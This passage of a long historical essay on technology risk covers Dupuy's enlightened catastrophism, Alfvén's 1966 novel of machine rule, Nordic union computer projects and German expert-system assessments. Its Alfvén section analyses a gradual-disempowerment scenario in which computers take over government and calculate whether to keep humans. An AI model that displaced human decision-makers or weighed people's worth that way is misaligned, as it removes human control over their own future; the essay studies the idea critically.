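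Dupuy and Grinbaum also had a moral objection to expected value. If two thirds of the balls in an urn are black, a person who bets on black is right to do so even if a white ball comes out. But when a man drives home drunk and skids over a pedestrian crossing, people judge him differently depending on whether a child was there. Dupuy and Grinbaum argued that later generations will also judge our gambles by the outcome. They may well do so, but somebody deciding today doesn't know the outcome, so the prospect of blame can't replace an estimate of the danger.

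### Projected time

Dupuy's remedy, enlightened catastrophism, asks people to treat the catastrophe as their fixed future in order to prevent it. He blamed their disbelief on the ordinary picture of time, which he calls occurring time. In this picture the past is fixed and the future branches like a tree, so a disaster is only one branch among many and doesn't seem quite real. He proposed another picture, projected time, for situations in which forecasts influence what they describe. It works like this:

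1. A public forecast changes behaviour. Suppose that when the radio predicts x thousand cars on a motorway, 90 − x/2 thousand turn up. If it predicts 80, many drivers stay at home and only 50 come.

2. The forecaster therefore looks for a number that is still right after the drivers have heard it. Solving x = 90 − x/2 gives x = 60. Mathematicians call this a fixed point.

3. Drivers who trust the forecast take 60 as settled and plan around it. In occurring time they would hold the past fixed and let the future vary. Now they hold the future fixed and let the past vary: if 70 thousand cars had been going to come, the radio would have said 70.

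4. By acting on the forecast, the drivers produce the traffic that it described. Past and future determine each other in a loop, although nothing has travelled backwards in time.

Dupuy (2010) pointed out in *Penser les événements extrêmes* that Al Gore used a similar device at the end of his film *An Inconvenient Truth*. Gore imagined the question future generations would ask about their parents' failure to act, and wanted his audience to hear it now.

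Forecasts about catastrophe can defeat themselves when people believe them. People who expect a disaster prevent it, while people who expect safety relax and the disaster happens. The prophet Jonah foretold the destruction of Nineveh, but its people repented and God spared them. According to the review *Making Catastrophe ‘Possible’*, one chapter of Dupuy's book contrasts Jonah with Hans Jonas. Jonas thought a failed prophecy could be a success, since "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming", a line quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*. He thought it very unjust to mock the alarmists afterwards. It can be hard to tell whether they deserve it. Programmers spent years repairing computers that might have failed on 1 January 2000, and little went wrong, even in countries that had done much less.

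Dupuy could not accept Jonas's answer, because a prophecy that people can falsify leaves the future open, and Dupuy thought an open future doesn't frighten them enough. He and Grinbaum therefore included the catastrophe in the fixed future with a "vanishing, but non-zero weight". If the weight were a probability, this would work. Suppose the chance of disaster is 22 per cent when nobody gives a warning, and each percentage point in an official forecast prompts precautions that lower the chance by ten points. A forecast of 2 per cent is then correct, because it lowers the chance by 20 points, from 22 per cent to 2. But economists have long calculated such self-consistent forecasts while still treating the future as a branching tree of possibilities.

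Dupuy and Grinbaum denied that the weight was a probability. They wrote that the catastrophe is inevitable, but that it will not occur if people apply the method properly. In a passage that The Philosophical Salon quotes, Dupuy applied the same idea to nuclear deterrence. He called the future a "superposition of states" that contains both nuclear escalation, whose threat frightens the adversaries, and its absence, which allows them to survive. The term comes from quantum physics, where each state in a superposition has a number from which physicists calculate its probability. It is unclear what Dupuy's superposition means unless its states have such numbers too, which would return him to the forecast of 2 per cent.

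Dupuy also had a more general defence, that the ordinary view of time has problems anyway. Stanford University's *Jean-Pierre Dupuy*, his account of his research, starts from an ancient argument that three axioms are incompatible: the past is fixed, the possible cannot lead to the impossible, and the future is open. One of them must be rejected, and in projected time Dupuy rejects the first. With Ghislain Fourny and Stéphane Reich, he also developed a version for game theory in which players assume that the others have predicted them perfectly. So projected time is coherent wherever a fixed point exists. But there is no fixed point when people prevent a catastrophe because they believe it will happen, and the defence does not resolve that case. Simmons (2016), in *Reasoning the Disaster*, quotes Dupuy's later claim that of an averted catastrophe "it will forever remain true that it could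 have taken place". But it is hard to see how the catastrophe could have taken place if the future was fixed all along.

People can use the method without accepting the metaphysics. A fire brigade can rehearse as if a particular building will burn without needing a theory of time. Dupuy would say that such a pretence is too weak to overcome disbelief when the danger is unprecedented. Whether he is right is a psychological question that his argument doesn't answer. He and Grinbaum took their example from Sir John Stevens, the head of London's police, who said in March 2004 that a terrorist attack was inevitable and that his job was to make sure it did not happen. Sixteen months later, bombers killed 52 people in London. Stevens's attitude may have prevented other attacks, but it didn't guarantee the result Dupuy and Grinbaum had promised.

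### Computers and surprise by design

Jonas said little about computers as a possible catastrophe. *Seventeenth Century and After* treated them as an example of dependence on technology. Older machines had made familiar things, such as cloth, more cheaply. Electronics imitated nothing in nature and served needs for information and control that industrial civilisation had created. A computer would have stood idle a century earlier, he wrote, but the world could no longer do without it. He concluded that "technology is stronger than politics".

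He exaggerated the idleness. The British government began paying Charles Babbage in the 1820s to build an engine to calculate mathematical tables, so the demand came before the machine. But the dependence was real, and it makes his ban harder to apply, because a society can refuse a new device much more easily than one its banks and hospitals already rely on.

Dupuy, who had written a history of cybernetics, was more interested in machines that exceed their makers' understanding. He and Grinbaum returned to a lecture that John von Neumann gave in California in 1948. The cyberneticians Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown that a network of simplified nerve cells can carry out any behaviour that can be described completely in a finite number of words. Von Neumann doubted that such descriptions were always practical. People can say exactly what makes a shape a triangle, but perhaps not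 what makes any two things look alike, and the shortest description of the ability to recognise likeness might be the network itself. He also conjectured that automata above a certain threshold of complexity could build others more complex than themselves. In Dupuy's account, von Neumann foresaw that the builder of automata would soon be as helpless before them as people are before complex natural phenomena.

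Dupuy and Grinbaum thought that losing control was becoming an ambition. Engineers had traditionally chosen a function and designed a structure to perform it. Those who wanted to imitate life would instead start a process and count it a success when the result surprised them. In future, they wrote, people would lose control of their creations "neither by error nor by terror" but by design, unlike the sorcerer's apprentice, who lost control by mistake. They drew on Hannah Arendt, who had written in 1958 that scientists were starting natural processes whose outcome they couldn't predict or reverse.

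Their evidence from nanotechnology was thin. One example was a group in Israel that had used DNA as a scaffold for assembling transistors, an ingenious technique but not one that was out of control. They also conceded that most existing nanotechnology consisted of new materials whose main danger was toxicity. The description fits large neural networks much better, because engineers choose the training procedure and then have to find out what the trained network can do. In 2006 the Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology advice from philosopher & physicist surprisingly useful* recommended their paper to American nanotechnology enthusiasts, though its writer admitted to not having read all of it.

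A process can surprise its makers, however, without escaping their control. A plant breeder astonished by a new rose can still dig it up. The danger arises when a surprising process also spreads or defends itself faster than its makers can respond, and Dupuy and Grinbaum didn't show that engineers wanted to lose control as well as to be surprised.

They recommended "ongoing normative assessment", in which scientists and the public keep revising both their forecasts and the standards by which they judge them. For a machine that keeps changing after its release, this is clearly better than a single inspection beforehand. But it works only while people can still act on what they learn, and Jonas had argued that this freedom shrinks with every step after the first.

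## Machine rule in fiction: Alfvén's novel of 1966

In 1966, thirteen years before Jonas's book, the Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén published the novel *Sagan om den stora datamaskinen* (*The Tale of the Big Computer*) under the name Olof Johannesson. Alfvén was a professor at the Royal Institute of Technology (KTH) in Stockholm and won the Nobel Prize in 1970. In the novel, people's freedom shrinks with every step, and by the end computers are calculating whether to keep any human beings.

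Anna Lundh recounts in Triple Canopy's *The Tale of the Big Computer* that Alfvén's novel began as a bedtime story. His daughter Inger, a writer, wanted a fairy tale for her five-year-old son, who was tired of Winnie the Pooh. In the first draft, two engineers and a woman with red lips discussed the future, and Inger told her father to find another angle. He turned it into a history book from the distant future and finished it in a few summer months.

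The novel's narrator, a historian, regards computers as the purpose of evolution. In this account, nature could not make computers directly out of minerals, so it first produced living things and human beings. Lundh concludes from the ending that the narrator is a computer, which is probably right, though the narrator never says so. *Johannesson, Olof* in the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction leaves open the possibility that the narrator is human. Some doubt is reasonable, because the narrator calls computers "they" and doesn't know what the most powerful of them will decide. If the narrator is human, the book is bleaker, because people have learned to discuss their own removal as a question of economy.

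### The handover

The narrator justifies machine rule with a "Sociological Complexity Theorem", according to which no human brain or group of brains can organise a society that is both stable and progressive. The narrator compares government to weather forecasting before computers, when a three-day forecast took more than three days to calculate. A government needs at least five years to notice a change in society and another five to act, by which time new inventions have changed society again. A badly designed thermostat also corrects too late, which makes a house swing between hot and cold.

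The narrator boasts of a mathematical proof but never gives it, and the argument has a gap. The harm a delay does depends on how fast conditions change. A delay of ten years is ruinous if conditions change every five years, but matters little if they change every fifty. Computers shorten the delay, but in the novel they also make society change faster, so the people who might supervise them fall further behind.

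In Alfvén's novel, people hand over power in small steps, most of which save somebody trouble. A business manager learns from a computer that one plan will lose money, another will gain a little and a third will gain a lot. He picks the third. He cannot check the calculation, and picking the largest of three numbers takes little skill, so when he goes on holiday he leaves the choice to the computer as well. Computers then take over buying. They also take over selling, because only a computer can out-argue another computer. Eventually they draw up the plans too.

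In the courts, computers allow laws to become as complicated as anyone likes, since no lawyer has to understand them. A convicted person keeps the right to appeal, but must find an error in a punched tape a mile long.

Technicians propose a new computer to reorganise the administration, and the ministers approve it without noticing that its wiring diagram shows it will replace them. They try to regain control, but none of them can program, and the machine is given a gilt frame and a crown.

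After that, every citizen becomes a member of parliament and votes from home. The computers rank the proposals and always list the best as No. 1. To save people the trouble, someone invents an "automatic voter", which votes for No. 1 and against the rest. Anyone may switch it off without penalty, but has little reason to unless he thinks he understands the bill better than the computers do. The reviewer in Schlock Value's *The End of Man? by Olof Johannesson (Hannes Alfvén)* (2013) liked this part best, because the device only speeds up the existing habit of voting with one's party.

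The narrator doesn't explain what makes No. 1 the best. In business the standard is profit. In politics the computers look for compromises that every group will accept, but nobody votes on whether that is the right standard. Alfvén's citizens have stopped settling such questions among themselves and never notice. Two years later, Habermas argued that citizens have to settle them this way.

### The disaster and its lesson

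One day the worldwide computer network stops. There is no food, water or heating, and within a year most of the population is dead. Survivors plunder museums for axes. They get some power stations running by hand, but these soon stop again because the factories that make spare parts are idle.

The chaos destroyed the evidence, so the narrator can offer only theories about the cause. A central computer may have sent a faulty signal that cut off its own power, which prevented it from sending a correction. Or the network, which could reassign computers from routine work to an emergency, may have reassigned the ones that ran the electricity supply. Others blame the organisers, who had abolished all occupations besides their own except programming and maintenance, so only rival organisers were left to remove. Their factions may have fought for control of the central computers in a war that lasted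 less than a second. The *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* entry gives human intervention as the cause, but Alfvén left the question open.

The survivors do not know what caused the collapse, but they blame human incompetence and greed for power. They exclude people first from maintaining the computers and then from building them, because engineers might panic or go on strike. They link about a hundred advanced computers into a "supercomputer" that can build others like itself out of raw materials from the mines.

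This was a poor inference, because two of the theories need no power struggle and it was people who restarted the machines after the disaster. In Luhmann's terms, the survivors attributed the loss to human decisions. They then removed humans from control instead of ending their dependence on the machines.

By the narrator's time, people live "like parasites" on machines that no longer need them. The supercomputers are studying what to do about this. Humans might be useful as insurance against another disaster and are too slow to organise a serious revolt, but they are expensive. The narrator asks whether society "can afford mankind" and expects the computers to keep at least a few people, as people kept a few horses after the invention of the engine. The decision may take a long time or come within microseconds.

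### Power before intelligence

In I. J. Good's intelligence explosion of 1965, machines first surpass people in intelligence, and any power they gain comes from that. In Alfvén's novel, they gain power first. His narrator ranks minds by a "coefficient of combination". The earliest computers score lower than a dog, and even the latest single computer scores lower than a human being. Only the supercomputers, which appear after the disaster, score higher. By this measure, the machines that replace managers, judges and ministers are less intelligent than the people they replace. They take over because they are faster at particular tasks, which people then forget how to do.

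Johan Fredrikzon, a historian of ideas at KTH, described the novel in a 2024 appeal on the funding site Manifund as a "creeping, subtle" version of Good's intelligence explosion. The comparison is loose, because Good's argument depends on machines repeatedly designing cleverer machines, and Alfvén never described that loop. His supercomputers do reproduce, and the narrator looks forward to even faster evolution, but the survivors wanted self-reproducing machines for security. The novel is closer to the 2025 argument about gradual disempowerment.

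The computers do not seize power either. The narrator says they have no desire for it, because they have always been sure of electricity and maintenance. Bostrom's instrumental convergence does not require such a desire, however, and Alfvén's computers calculate what it costs to feed people even though they bear them no ill will.

The two accounts also differ about when people could intervene. In Good's account, nearly everything depends on how people build the first such machine. Alfvén's characters have many chances to stop, but none seems important enough to take. For much of the story they could also switch the computers off, though the disaster shows what would happen if they did.

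### A conceivable path

In the same appeal, Fredrikzon called the novel the first work he knew of to depict existential risk from superintelligence through a breakdown of governance. That category did not exist in 1966, and parts of the story are older. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live in underground cells, depend on one machine for everything and die when it fails. In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the last story in *I, Robot*, computers run the world economy because they do it better, and people lose their say in the future. Forster's machine is not superintelligent and Asimov's computers protect humanity, so Alfvén may have been the first to combine these elements.

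Civilisation recovers from the disaster, so it is not an existential catastrophe. The ending is one if the computers decide not to keep any people. Even if they keep a small colony of people, humanity will have permanently lost control of its future.

Alfvén described how people could lose power to machines that need not be cleverer than they are or hostile. A story like this can refute the general claim that one of those traits is necessary, and most of its steps are easy to imagine. However, some are easy because Alfvén stipulated them. The narrator simply states that the theorem has been proved, and every country takes the same course because technology is "by its nature universal".

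The novel cannot show how likely its path to machine rule is. If the story needs seven steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance of the whole sequence is 0.8<sup>7</sup>, or about 21 per cent. Every further detail makes the story more vivid but less probable. But other routes might lead to the same end, so the overall chance of losing control could be higher than the chance of this one story.

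Alfvén's success in predicting gadgets is weak evidence that he was right about parliaments. He foresaw meetings by screen, shopping from home and a wrist device that reports its wearer's position and pulse. But he also expected big cities to empty once people could work from home, which has not happened.

### From the future of computing to privacy

Swedish critics immediately suspected a pseudonym, and one suggested that the author came from a computer laboratory. Alfvén's name was public within weeks, and the book was a success. The composer Karl-Birger Blomdahl, who had already made an opera of Harry Martinson's space epic *Aniara*, persuaded the Royal Opera in Stockholm to commission one based on Alfvén's novel. He told reporters in 1967 that he "would be pleased to be replaced by a supercomputer". He died of a heart attack in 1968, just before he was to start composing the opera.

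Politicians were slower to respond. Ilshammar (2007), in *When Computers Became Dangerous*, counted the bills and questions about computers in the Swedish parliament from 1960 to 1973. The number rose from the mid-1960s, but the tone changed abruptly only between 1969 and 1970, when more members began to question the technology. A 1967 article in *Svensk Tidskrift*, typical of the earlier mood, reported a finding that big American companies were pulling ahead of European ones because they made better use of computers.

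The public debate broke out in October 1970, over a census. Critics objected that the authorities could link personal files and sell the data, and the parliamentary ombudsman had to rule on 23 complaints. In a survey that autumn, though, 71 per cent of respondents thought the census useful, and only 13 per cent had felt uneasy about some of the questions. Ilshammar considers Alfvén's warning somewhat before its time, because it came almost four years before the debate and because the debate was mainly about privacy, not dependence on vulnerable systems.

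Fredrikzon agrees with Ilshammar that attention turned to data and privacy, but he thinks this growing concern interrupted a debate about the future of computing that the novel had started among politicians and intellectuals. Ilshammar's newspaper sample covers only October 1970, so he could have missed an earlier discussion in the press, but Fredrikzon gives no examples of one.

Privacy was also a much easier problem to act on than a country gradually ceasing to understand its own administration. A citizen can complain about a file, and a parliament can require a licence for it, as Sweden's did in 1973. According to Ilshammar's summary, the historian of ideas Sven-Eric Liedman thought this loss of understanding was the real threat in the novel. He saw its government as milder than the one in Orwell's *1984* and more dangerous for that reason, because people lose the will and the ability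 to think for themselves.

### Rediscovery

Naomi Walford's English translation appeared in 1968, in London as *The Great Computer* and in New York as *The Tale of the Big Computer*. A 1969 paperback was retitled *The End of Man?*, and its back cover advertised a "nightmare battle" between humans and machines that does not occur in the book. A German edition followed in 1970, and in 1973 the computer scientist and politician Klaus Brunnstein used it to start a public discussion about the role of computers.

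An opera based on the novel finally reached the stage in December 2022. According to KTH's *Nobel laureate Alfvén’s visionary portrayal of computers in the distant future* (2022), Åsa and Carl Unander-Scharin wrote it for the hall of the university's former nuclear reactor, with a recorded singer as the voice from the future. Leif Handberg, who managed the project, called the book a cult classic in Silicon Valley. Fredrikzon, writing from Stanford in 2024, called it largely forgotten outside Sweden. His description fits better with the fact that no new English edition appeared for more than half a century.

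Fredrikzon wanted to produce a new edition himself and asked for $20,000 to cover a new translation, his own work and publicity. In November 2024 he reported that Stanford University Press was interested but that he still needed the money. His profile on the funding site Manifund, *Johan Fredrikzon*, shows an empty account and a project on the history of AI as an existential risk that is waiting for a signed grant agreement. His KTH profile, also titled *Johan Fredrikzon*, runs to October 2026 and does not include the new edition among its current and forthcoming books.

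## Scandinavian trade-union computer projects

The ministers in Alfvén's novel lose power partly because none of them understands the wiring diagram of the machine that replaces them. In the 1970s Nordic trade unions tried to prevent their members from losing power in the same way. They treated control over computers as something to bargain for, like wages, and tested the idea in working factories, repair shops and newspapers.

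### The metalworkers' project

Kristen Nygaard, research director of the Norwegian Computing Center in Oslo, had designed the programming language Simula with Ole-Johan Dahl. Simula could model the queue in a shop or the flow of goods through a warehouse, and Nygaard worried that only employers would benefit from such tools. From 1967 he lectured at the trade unions' school outside Oslo. Meanwhile, local branches of the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union were asking their head office about new numerically controlled machines, and nobody there was sure how to answer. In 1970 the union's congress resolved to oppose systems that treated people as "a mechanical and programmable production factor".

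The union then applied for public research money. *The Trade Unions* (Nygaard and Bergo, 1975) called the resulting research project the first major one in Norway that a union had conducted without employers taking part. According to *The Development of Computer Policies in Government, Political Parties, and Trade Unions* (Elgsaas and Hegna, 2009), the industry's employers' organisation wanted to move the project to the technical institute in Trondheim, away from the "radical researchers" in Oslo, but the union refused. Work began in January 1971 with the union's local branches at four firms: Hydraulikk in Brattvåg, the arms maker Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, the electrical manufacturer NEBB in Oslo and the Øglænd bicycle factory in Sandnes.

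Under the original plan, the researchers would study two or three computer systems for planning production, survey the union's goals and turn them into demands. They wrote several papers that spring, but the factory representatives couldn't see what to do with them. In *Scandinavian Design*, the Swedish researcher Pelle Ehn blames a method borrowed from management consultants. A manager who commissions a report on production planning already knows what he wants from it, because managers have discussed their goals for decades. The union had no agreed goals in this field, so it couldn't use the findings.

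In the autumn of 1971 the project reversed the roles, with the union branches choosing the problems and the researchers helping them. The steering committee also redefined a result as any action by the union, central or local, that used the project's support to seek more influence over data processing and control at work, so a report was useful only if it led to such action.

The researchers finished a textbook in May 1972, and that summer the branches started their own investigations. Groups of workers met for two or three hours at least twice a week. At Kongsberg they evaluated a new control system, and at Øglænd they examined the planning of a new production building. By the time the project ended in the spring of 1973, about 120 people had helped write eight reports.

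The new definition of a result made the reports less likely to go unread, but it counted attempts whether or not they succeeded. A demand qualified even if management rejected it, while a careful finding that a system was harmless did not. Whether the workers gained any control depended on what employers conceded.

### Data agreements

Unions won their first concession in 1974 at the tyre maker Viking-Askim, where management wanted a computer system to control production and the local union branch asked Nygaard for help. Management and the branch signed what Elgsaas and Hegna call the world's first data agreement. It gave employees a right to information about such systems and a part in designing, introducing and using them.

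In April 1975 the national confederations of unions and employers reached a framework agreement on the same lines. Managers had to inform shop stewards early enough for them to comment before a decision took effect, and "in a language that can be understood by nonspecialists". The stewards could see all hardware and software documentation, and branches could elect special data shop stewards. The Working Environment Act of 1977 then gave workers in every Norwegian enterprise a right to information, training and a part in designing planning and control systems, whether or not these systems used computers.

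The requirement to consult early matters because systems are cheaper to change before they are installed. Suppose that a change costs 50,000 kroner while the system is still on paper and 2 million once it is running. An employer can afford to accept an objection at the design stage, but will probably refuse even a reasonable request after installation. The agreement gave stewards no veto, but it made managers listen to them before changes became expensive.

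Elgsaas and Hegna write that computers entered Norwegian workplaces in the 1970s and 1980s mostly without conflict, and they give much of the credit to the unions and the Act. They may be right, but Elgsaas sat on the project's steering committee, and they do not compare Norway with a country that had no such agreements. There may also have been little conflict because stewards seldom objected.

### Which humans?

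Ehn and his colleagues, who followed Nygaard, argued that workers needed rights of this kind because owners and workers have opposed interests. They rejected the "harmony view", according to which workplace conflicts are misunderstandings that good analysis can clear up. An owner may want a machine to take over the skilled part of a job so that cheaper workers can do the rest, while the skilled worker wants to keep that part. Better communication would only make this disagreement clearer. German researchers on skilled work had similar concerns.

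On this view, a demand that humans stay in control of machines must specify which humans. A computer that times a mechanic's every movement may be entirely under human control, but it is controlled by the mechanic's manager rather than the mechanic.

The theory also explains why the researchers distrusted mere participation. In the late 1960s, Swedish employers and unions ran joint experiments in which workers helped redesign their own jobs. According to Ehn, managers mainly wanted to solve their staffing problems, and they kept overall control of planning. He concluded that workers also needed to investigate independently, with experts they chose, before they negotiated.

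Owners and workers have opposed interests, but they must also share an interest in keeping the business going, because bargaining works only if each side has something to lose when the talks fail. Workers also have conflicts with one another, as the newspaper project of the 1980s later showed.

### The repair shop at Örebro

In Sweden the issue arose from a strike. On 9 December 1969, 35 miners walked out at Svappavaara. The strike soon grew to nearly 5,000 miners and lasted two months. In *Maktens maskiner* (2024), Kaijser, Sjöblom and colleagues trace the walkout to the mining company's plan for new piece rates, based on time measurements that covered even visits to the toilet. Parliament responded to this and later strikes with a series of labour laws. The most important was the co-determination act of 1977, which requires employers to negotiate before making major changes but lets them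 decide if the talks fail. Prime Minister Olof Palme called the act the greatest reform since universal suffrage, but many union members were soon disappointed.

Ehn's DEMOS project, whose name stood for democratic control and planning, ran from 1975 to 1979. It worked with union branches at the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet*, the Oxelösund steelworks, the PUB department store in Stockholm and the State Railways' locomotive repair shop in Örebro. The railways had announced in 1974 that they would introduce a planning system in Örebro called ISA-KLAR, which would divide each repair into tiny steps, such as crawling into position and removing a cotter pin, and prescribe their order, tools and timing.

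The union had representatives in management's project groups, but after two years they had achieved little. In March 1976 the branch set up a group of 14 members and asked the DEMOS researchers to check the system's timings. The group and the researchers agreed that the timings were minor compared with the loss of skill. The group then studied how the shop worked. It found that repairers wasted a lot of time looking for tools and spare parts, a problem that a timetable of movements would not solve.

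With support from the national union, the branch demanded that ISA-KLAR stop until both sides had agreed on how to design and use it. Management accepted and appointed two planning groups, each with two repair workers, a supervisor and a technician. The groups proposed that every worker should learn the whole repair and that teams should plan their own work. In 1978 the branch also demanded that the employer pay for an independent union investigation of any such system, as part of the investment.

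In 1975 the repairers had no control over ISA-KLAR, although an engineer examining it would have found nothing uncontrollable about it. By 1978 they had a good deal of control because they had learned enough to propose an alternative and their union was strong enough to make management consider it, not because of any advance in engineering. Whether people can control a machine therefore depends partly on their rights and knowledge, which nobody can discover by inspecting the machine.

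It is harder to say how much the workers' own efforts contributed. Ehn quotes a 1988 review that credits the union's outlook, the collective agreement and a real dialogue with management. But the shop also had a new director who agreed with the union on many points. The State Railways also had no rival railway to undercut them, which probably helped. Austria could likewise leave its reactor idle because its neighbours gained little from its decision not to use it.

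The Danish sister project, DUE, ran from 1977 to 1980 and had its longest effect through teaching. Bødker (1996) reports in *Creating Conditions for Participation* that it offered a one-week course for up to 500 union members a year for about 13 years, or at most 6,500 people in total. Participants spent much of the week planning what they would do when they returned to work. The Swedish unions' study circle on computers, which began in 1978, was less intensive but reached 100,000 people. Danish citizens' panels later consulted lay people about technology too, but panel members were not bargaining with an employer.

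### Cardboard printers

By 1980 the researchers had noticed that a local union could influence how an employer introduced a computer but had little influence over the computer itself. If the only system on sale was designed for a clerk who would follow its instructions, bargaining could not turn it into a craftsman's tool. *Designing Democracy* (Lundin, 2011) reports that the researchers concluded that unions, which had so far followed a "defensive" strategy of limiting the damage through laws and agreements, should go on the "offensive" and develop their own technology.

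The Nordic Graphic Workers' Union and researchers in Stockholm and Aarhus ran the UTOPIA project from 1981 to the mid-1980s. Newspaper owners hoped that journalists with computers would take over page layout from typographers. The union and the researchers aimed to design a system that typographers would operate with their existing skills.

The researchers began with diagrams of information flows, which meant little to the typographers, but had more success with mock-ups. In *Co-operative Design*, Bødker, Ehn and colleagues recall wooden mice, a cardboard laser printer and paper menus, with which the typographers could lay out a page as if the equipment existed and show the designers what was wrong instead of describing it. In 1983 the project published requirements for new systems, which unions used in negotiations, and the newspaper *Aftonbladet* tried out a pilot image-processing system.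 About 50,000 union members received the final newsletter.

The commercial system, TIPS, never reached the market in the form the project team wanted. Its Swedish supplier ran short of capital and sold the rights to a company interested mainly in images. The typographers and journalists also failed to agree on how to divide the work, although the team had found arrangements that harmed neither group. Ehn thought this disagreement, rather than the owners or the technology, might decide the outcome.

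Historians disagree about the effect on jobs. Lundin cites an observer who noted in 1990 that Swedish graphic workers had kept their occupation far better than those in Britain and the United States. Kaijser and colleagues, who include Lundin, write that the concrete results were small and that Nordic typographers eventually lost their newspaper jobs too. Both accounts can be true if the unions delayed the loss. Any such delay may have been due more to the strength of Nordic unions than to UTOPIA, since the unions would have bargained hard without it.

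### Strong unions and imported software

Project participants Bødker and colleagues wrote in 2000 that the early projects had improved laws, agreements and the unions' understanding, but that work itself "did not really become more 'rewarding'". Unions were weaker by the late 1990s, yet in the researchers' experience work was changing in the direction the unions had once proposed, because top managers now wanted it. This is hard to reconcile with a theory that workers' and managers' interests are opposed. A defender of the theory can reply that managers adopted skilled teamwork when it was profitable and could drop it when it no longer was, whereas an agreement gives workers something to rely on. The researchers had also changed, and described themselves as "no longer dissidents".

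Bødker had already pointed out that the projects relied on unions as natural allies, although by the 1990s unions often were not. She also described what happened when organisations bought standard products. In 1990 she and her colleagues began designing new systems with staff at the Aarhus branch of the Danish labour inspectorate, but headquarters then decided to buy ordinary PCs. The researchers considered giving up, but stayed to help the staff adapt Windows and WordPerfect to their work. The staff could write shortcuts for their standard letters but had no say in which features WordPerfect's American maker included.

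TCO, the Swedish confederation of white-collar unions, did change foreign products, using a different method. In the 1980s its members complained of eye trouble from computer screens. TCO gave them a checklist of 22 questions in 1986, then published a brochure for people who bought screens, and in 1992 introduced a label for products that passed tests of ergonomics, environmental impact and energy use. Manufacturers wanted the label because buyers asked for it. By 2000 more than 100 million people had labelled equipment, though most didn't know that a Swedish union organisation had created the label. Laboratory tests can measure the radiation from a screen but not whether a planning program will make a job dull, because that depends on how the employer uses it.

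### Bargaining over AI

Nordic unions are using the same instruments for artificial intelligence, though unevenly. On 2 October 2026 the Norwegian government signed an AI agreement with the eight main employer and employee organisations. Bevanger (2026), in *Tripartite “superpower” to help roll out AI in Norwegian working life*, reports that the agreement is the first of its kind in the Nordic countries and that none of the others plans one. The parties promise to train employees, share experience and introduce AI in line with the Working Environment Act. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Regjeringen og arbeidslivet inngår KI-avtale* calls it a letter of intent, which suggests that unions will have to rely on older instruments for enforceable rights.

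Those instruments have lasted. The *Hovedavtale/Parallellavtale 2026-2029* (2026) still has a section on "computer-based systems", and the *Hovedavtale mellom NHO NITO, 2026-2029* (2026), between the employers' confederation NHO and the engineers' union NITO, has a chapter on technology in the firm. Spekter and YS Spekter's *Protokoll fra de innledende forhandlingene om overenskomstrevisjon 2024* (2024) includes an annex on AI for the period 2024 to 2026.

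Practice lags behind the texts. In a June 2026 survey of Norwegians with higher education, one in four said union representatives had no part in introducing AI at their workplace. Hilde Nagell, who has written a book on Norway's computing pioneers, argues in *LO hadde en hånd på rattet da datamaskinene kom* (Hagen, 2026) that the union movement has forgotten the clear conditions it once set for new technology.

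The Swedish figures are worse. *AI kommer i små steg* (Feldbaum 2026) reports that 83 per cent of the workplace branches of Unionen, a large white-collar union, say their employer has introduced AI. Only 16 per cent have discussed or negotiated it, or plan to. At the mining company Boliden, the branch bargained over a positioning system so that managers could not use it to comment on toilet breaks, which was also the grievance in 1969. But the branch's representative, Andreas Mårtensson, asks whether the system is still the one they negotiated after five years of updates. He also wonders whether a union should demand talks when Microsoft Teams starts to show where people are.

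The data agreements suited a system that a firm designed, documented and installed once. An AI product may change every month, and its documentation may reveal little about how a trained network will behave. Unions could ask for new talks whenever an update changes what a system records or decides about employees, but a union branch would need to notice the change, which even the employer might have missed.

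Many of these products also come from abroad, as WordPerfect did. Håbrekke (2026) covered the Norwegian signing in *Spillereglene i norsk arbeidsliv må gjelde for tek-gigantene òg* ("The rules of Norwegian working life must apply to the technology giants too"). None of the technology giants signed the agreement.

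## German assessments of expert systems

The West German parliament tried to start at an earlier stage than the Nordic unions, which bargained over systems that employers were about to install. From 1985 its commissions studied expert systems, the most heavily promoted form of AI in that decade, although hardly any were in regular use. Researchers in Karlsruhe then asked developers how their projects had gone, and the answers can be used to check the earlier assessments.

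### How an expert system works

An expert system has a knowledge base, which holds rules, and an inference engine, a program that applies them. A knowledge engineer interviews experts and writes down what they know as rules. For a pump in a chemical plant, three of them might be:

1. If the motor is running and the flow is low, the fault is in the pipework.
2. If the fault is in the pipework and the pressure is high, the filter is blocked.
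3. If the fault is in the pipework and the pressure is low, the pipe is leaking.

A worker enters that the motor is running, the flow is low and the pressure is high. The engine applies rule 1 and adds the rule's conclusion to the facts. Rule 2 now applies, so the system recommends cleaning the filter. If the worker asks why, an explanation component lists rules 1 and 2. The engineer can add a rule about valves later without rewriting the engine.

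Suppose the flow meter is broken. The system has no rule about the meter, so it still recommends cleaning the filter. An experienced fitter might notice that the needle hasn't moved all week. Developers call this weakness brittleness. A brittle system can be reliable within its field but fail abruptly at the edge of it.

Stanford researchers built MYCIN in the 1970s to recommend treatment for serious infections. Because medical rules are rarely certain, the program gave each rule a number for its strength. If two rules supported the same diagnosis with strengths a and b, it combined them as a + b(1 − a), so 0.6 and 0.5 made 0.8. The formula treats the rules as independent evidence, so if both depend on the same symptom, it counts that symptom twice. Even so, in a 1979 test on ten cases of meningitis, outside specialists approved of MYCIN's advice more often than that of Stanford's own experts,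 though doctors never used the program in routine care.

Results like these raised hopes, and Japan's announcement of a "fifth generation" of computers that would process knowledge added fear of falling behind. West Germany made AI a university subject and founded research institutes for it. *Künstliche Intelligenz im Härtetest der kommerziellen Praxis* (Frederichs and Rader 1993) describes courses to retrain unemployed graduates as knowledge engineers, which closed quietly a few years later.

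### Technology assessment reaches the Bundestag

Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely consequences, usually to advise a parliament or government. The United States Congress created an office for it in 1972. The Christian Democrats, then in opposition, proposed one for the Bundestag in 1973, but the proposal failed. Governing parties had little reason to want an office that might give their opponents arguments to use against them.

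In 1985 the Bundestag set up a temporary inquiry commission on technology assessment. In such commissions, according to the Bundestag, outside experts and members of parliament work together on equal terms. The commission held a public hearing on human creativity and artificial intelligence. In March 1987 the Bundestag published a volume of the commission's material on expert systems in production, administration, the crafts and medicine. A second commission started work later that year and also examined expert systems.

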